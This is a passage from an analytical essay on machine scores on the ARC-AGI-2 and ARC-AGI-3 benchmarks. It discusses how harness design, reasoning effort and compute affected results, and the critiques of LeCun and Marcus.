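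ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games that come without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying actions. According to *Schema* (2026), which describes an AI agent for these games, there are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for official testing and 55 reserved for a competition.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores machines on how many actions they take, not how much computing they use. A machine's score on a level is the square of its efficiency, which is the number of actions a typical successful human takes divided by the number the machine takes. If people need 20 actions, a machine that needs 40 scores 25 per cent and one that needs 200 scores 1 per cent. A machine that eventually solves a level by trying moves blindly therefore scores almost nothing. Squaring also makes progress look more sudden, because a machine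 that cuts its actions from 200 to 20 goes from 1 to 100 per cent.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
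| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |

The last two rows differ only in the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns the model's moves to the game. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, uses a standard harness for all developers. With it, the model can carry forward only its own written notes from one move to the next. The other harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises the history when it gets too long.

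Astra's runs cost $26,098 and $18,817, or about $475 and $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted plus $5 per game completed, or at most about $18 per attempt, so even Astra's cheaper run cost about twenty times as much per game as a human tester.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with its own context management and maximum reasoning, needed fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96 per cent of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines, even after machines could finish the games. Astra wrote compact notes, almost like algebra, on where objects were and how they moved, and used them to plan. This is strong evidence against the view that such systems can learn new skills only by practising them an enormous amount.

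The score counts the moves made in each game, but not the vast training that came before it. Developers can also build similar games and train models on them, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had already warned that the reasoning of leading models depended on what their training covered. Astra remains a far less efficient learner than a child under Chollet's definition, which counts all that experience. This matters less for a forecast of strong AI than for a definition of intelligence, because a machine that could pick up any new job as quickly as a person would be a strong AI, however much training it had needed.

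### What caused the gains

Astra scored 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the same standard harness, so the gain came from the newer model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits large investments in pre-training (learning to predict text), reinforcement learning and alignment, without saying how much each contributed. OpenAI hasn't published Astra's training compute either. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* quotes ARC Prize attributing Opus 5's earlier jump to stronger logical reasoning, but more compute or better training could have produced that stronger reasoning.

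Changing the software around a model can raise its score without changing the model itself. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when the harness kept the model's reasoning and summarised its history. Sol also wrote a sixth as many tokens, because it no longer had to work out the game again before every move. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent, so ARC Prize's statement that people can solve all the games doesn't mean that a typical person scores 100.

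ARC Prize also ran Astra at different levels of reasoning effort, which change the inference compute.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
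| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

On the standard harness, raising Astra's reasoning effort from none to the maximum increased its score by 27.5 points and nearly halved the cost, presumably because it wasted fewer moves. With the better memory, the effort setting hardly mattered. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the better memory and no reasoning than with maximum reasoning on the standard harness. It also criticises the popular comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, since the two scores came from different harnesses.

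Some critics concluded that Astra's result was mostly software. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* objects that rival developers can't use OpenAI's harness. But Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the neutral harness, more than a hundred times the best score in March. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet forbids software made for the benchmark but allows general settings available to every customer. The rule makes sense because specialised software may work only on the games its designers had in mind. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one such harness that raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0 to 97.1 per cent but left it at 0 on another game.

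### Which gains came from new ideas

A larger training run of the same kind needs no new idea about intelligence, though it may need a lot of engineering. Using reinforcement learning to train language models to reason at length was a new idea, although reinforcement learning itself is decades old. ARC-AGI-1 scores had barely moved for four years before this method raised them, so Chollet was largely right that bigger models alone wouldn't pass his test. But the idea came from a company already building language models, and it works by using more compute. Sutton recommends this kind of method, and it fits the third premise well.

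Keeping a model's reasoning between moves is also an idea, though a modest one. It took no theory of intelligence to see that a player does better if it remembers its plans. Sol used fewer tokens, so the gain didn't depend on extra inference compute.

Some researchers have gone much further with very little compute. ARC Prize gave its top paper award for 2025 to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, which repeatedly revises its answer. It has 7 million parameters, a 25,000th as many as GPT-3, and scored about 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger used no neural network in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their program searches for short rules that explain the examples, and it scored 13.33 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 per task. Good ideas can therefore replace a great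 deal of compute on a narrow test. But both systems were designed around grid puzzles, and neither can write an essay or come close to the large models' scores.

### LeCun and Marcus on language models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus still expect current methods to fall short. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported that LeCun called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He argues that text leaves out most of what animals learn by seeing and acting, and that a machine needs an internal model of the world to predict the effects of its actions.

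He has also argued that errors build up as a model writes. If each token has a 0.1 per cent chance of ruining the answer, a 20,000-token answer would be right about twice in a billion attempts. This calculation assumes that no error can be repaired, but models that reason for 20,000 tokens do solve hard mathematics problems, so they must be able to detect and correct many of their mistakes.

Astra's notes on game mechanics are evidence against the claim that language models can't form a model of an unfamiliar world. But the game worlds are small and have fixed rules. ARC Prize says that they don't represent the complexity of the real world, and that it isn't claiming Astra is AGI. LeCun is mainly concerned with the physical world, and a grid game shows very little about that.

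Marcus disputed that Astra was AGI, as the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported that September. He has long complained that language models make confident mistakes, and he doesn't expect larger models to fix this because he blames the method. The mistakes have continued. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that the best model on a test of factual recall scored 54 on a scale from −100 to +100. The test subtracts wrong answers from right ones and counts declined questions as zero. The score could therefore mean 77 per cent right and 23 per cent wrong, or 54 per cent right and no answer to the rest. Marcus's complaint is still fair in either case. Whether more compute will fix the problem depends on how quickly errors fall as models grow, which can't be judged from a single score.

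Marcus recommends combining neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning. Astra did something like this when ARC Prize let it run its own code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. People who agree with Marcus can count this as support for hybrid systems, though his opponents can reply that no one had to design the hybrid, because a trained network wrote the symbolic part.

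### Evidence that could decide the question

The most useful experiment would be to train a family of models by the same methods but with very different amounts of compute, then test them with the same harness on a new set of unfamiliar games. If scores rose steadily with compute to human level, it would be hard to argue that an idea was missing. If they levelled off far below that, and a new method then raised them without extra compute, the critics would have a much stronger case. Developers could run this experiment, but the published scores come from models that differ in size, training and software all at once.

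Machines took five years to score 75 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, about sixteen months to pass 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and less than six months to reach 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended invention, with no fixed rule for what counts as winning. Such a test would target a weakness of current training, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. Rapid success on it would undermine Dreyfus's and Chollet's objections more than another solved game would. Scores that stayed near zero while training compute grew a hundredfold would support them, as the stall on ARC-AGI-1 once did. Reasoning models ended that stall after about four years, but the next missing idea could take much more or much less time to find.
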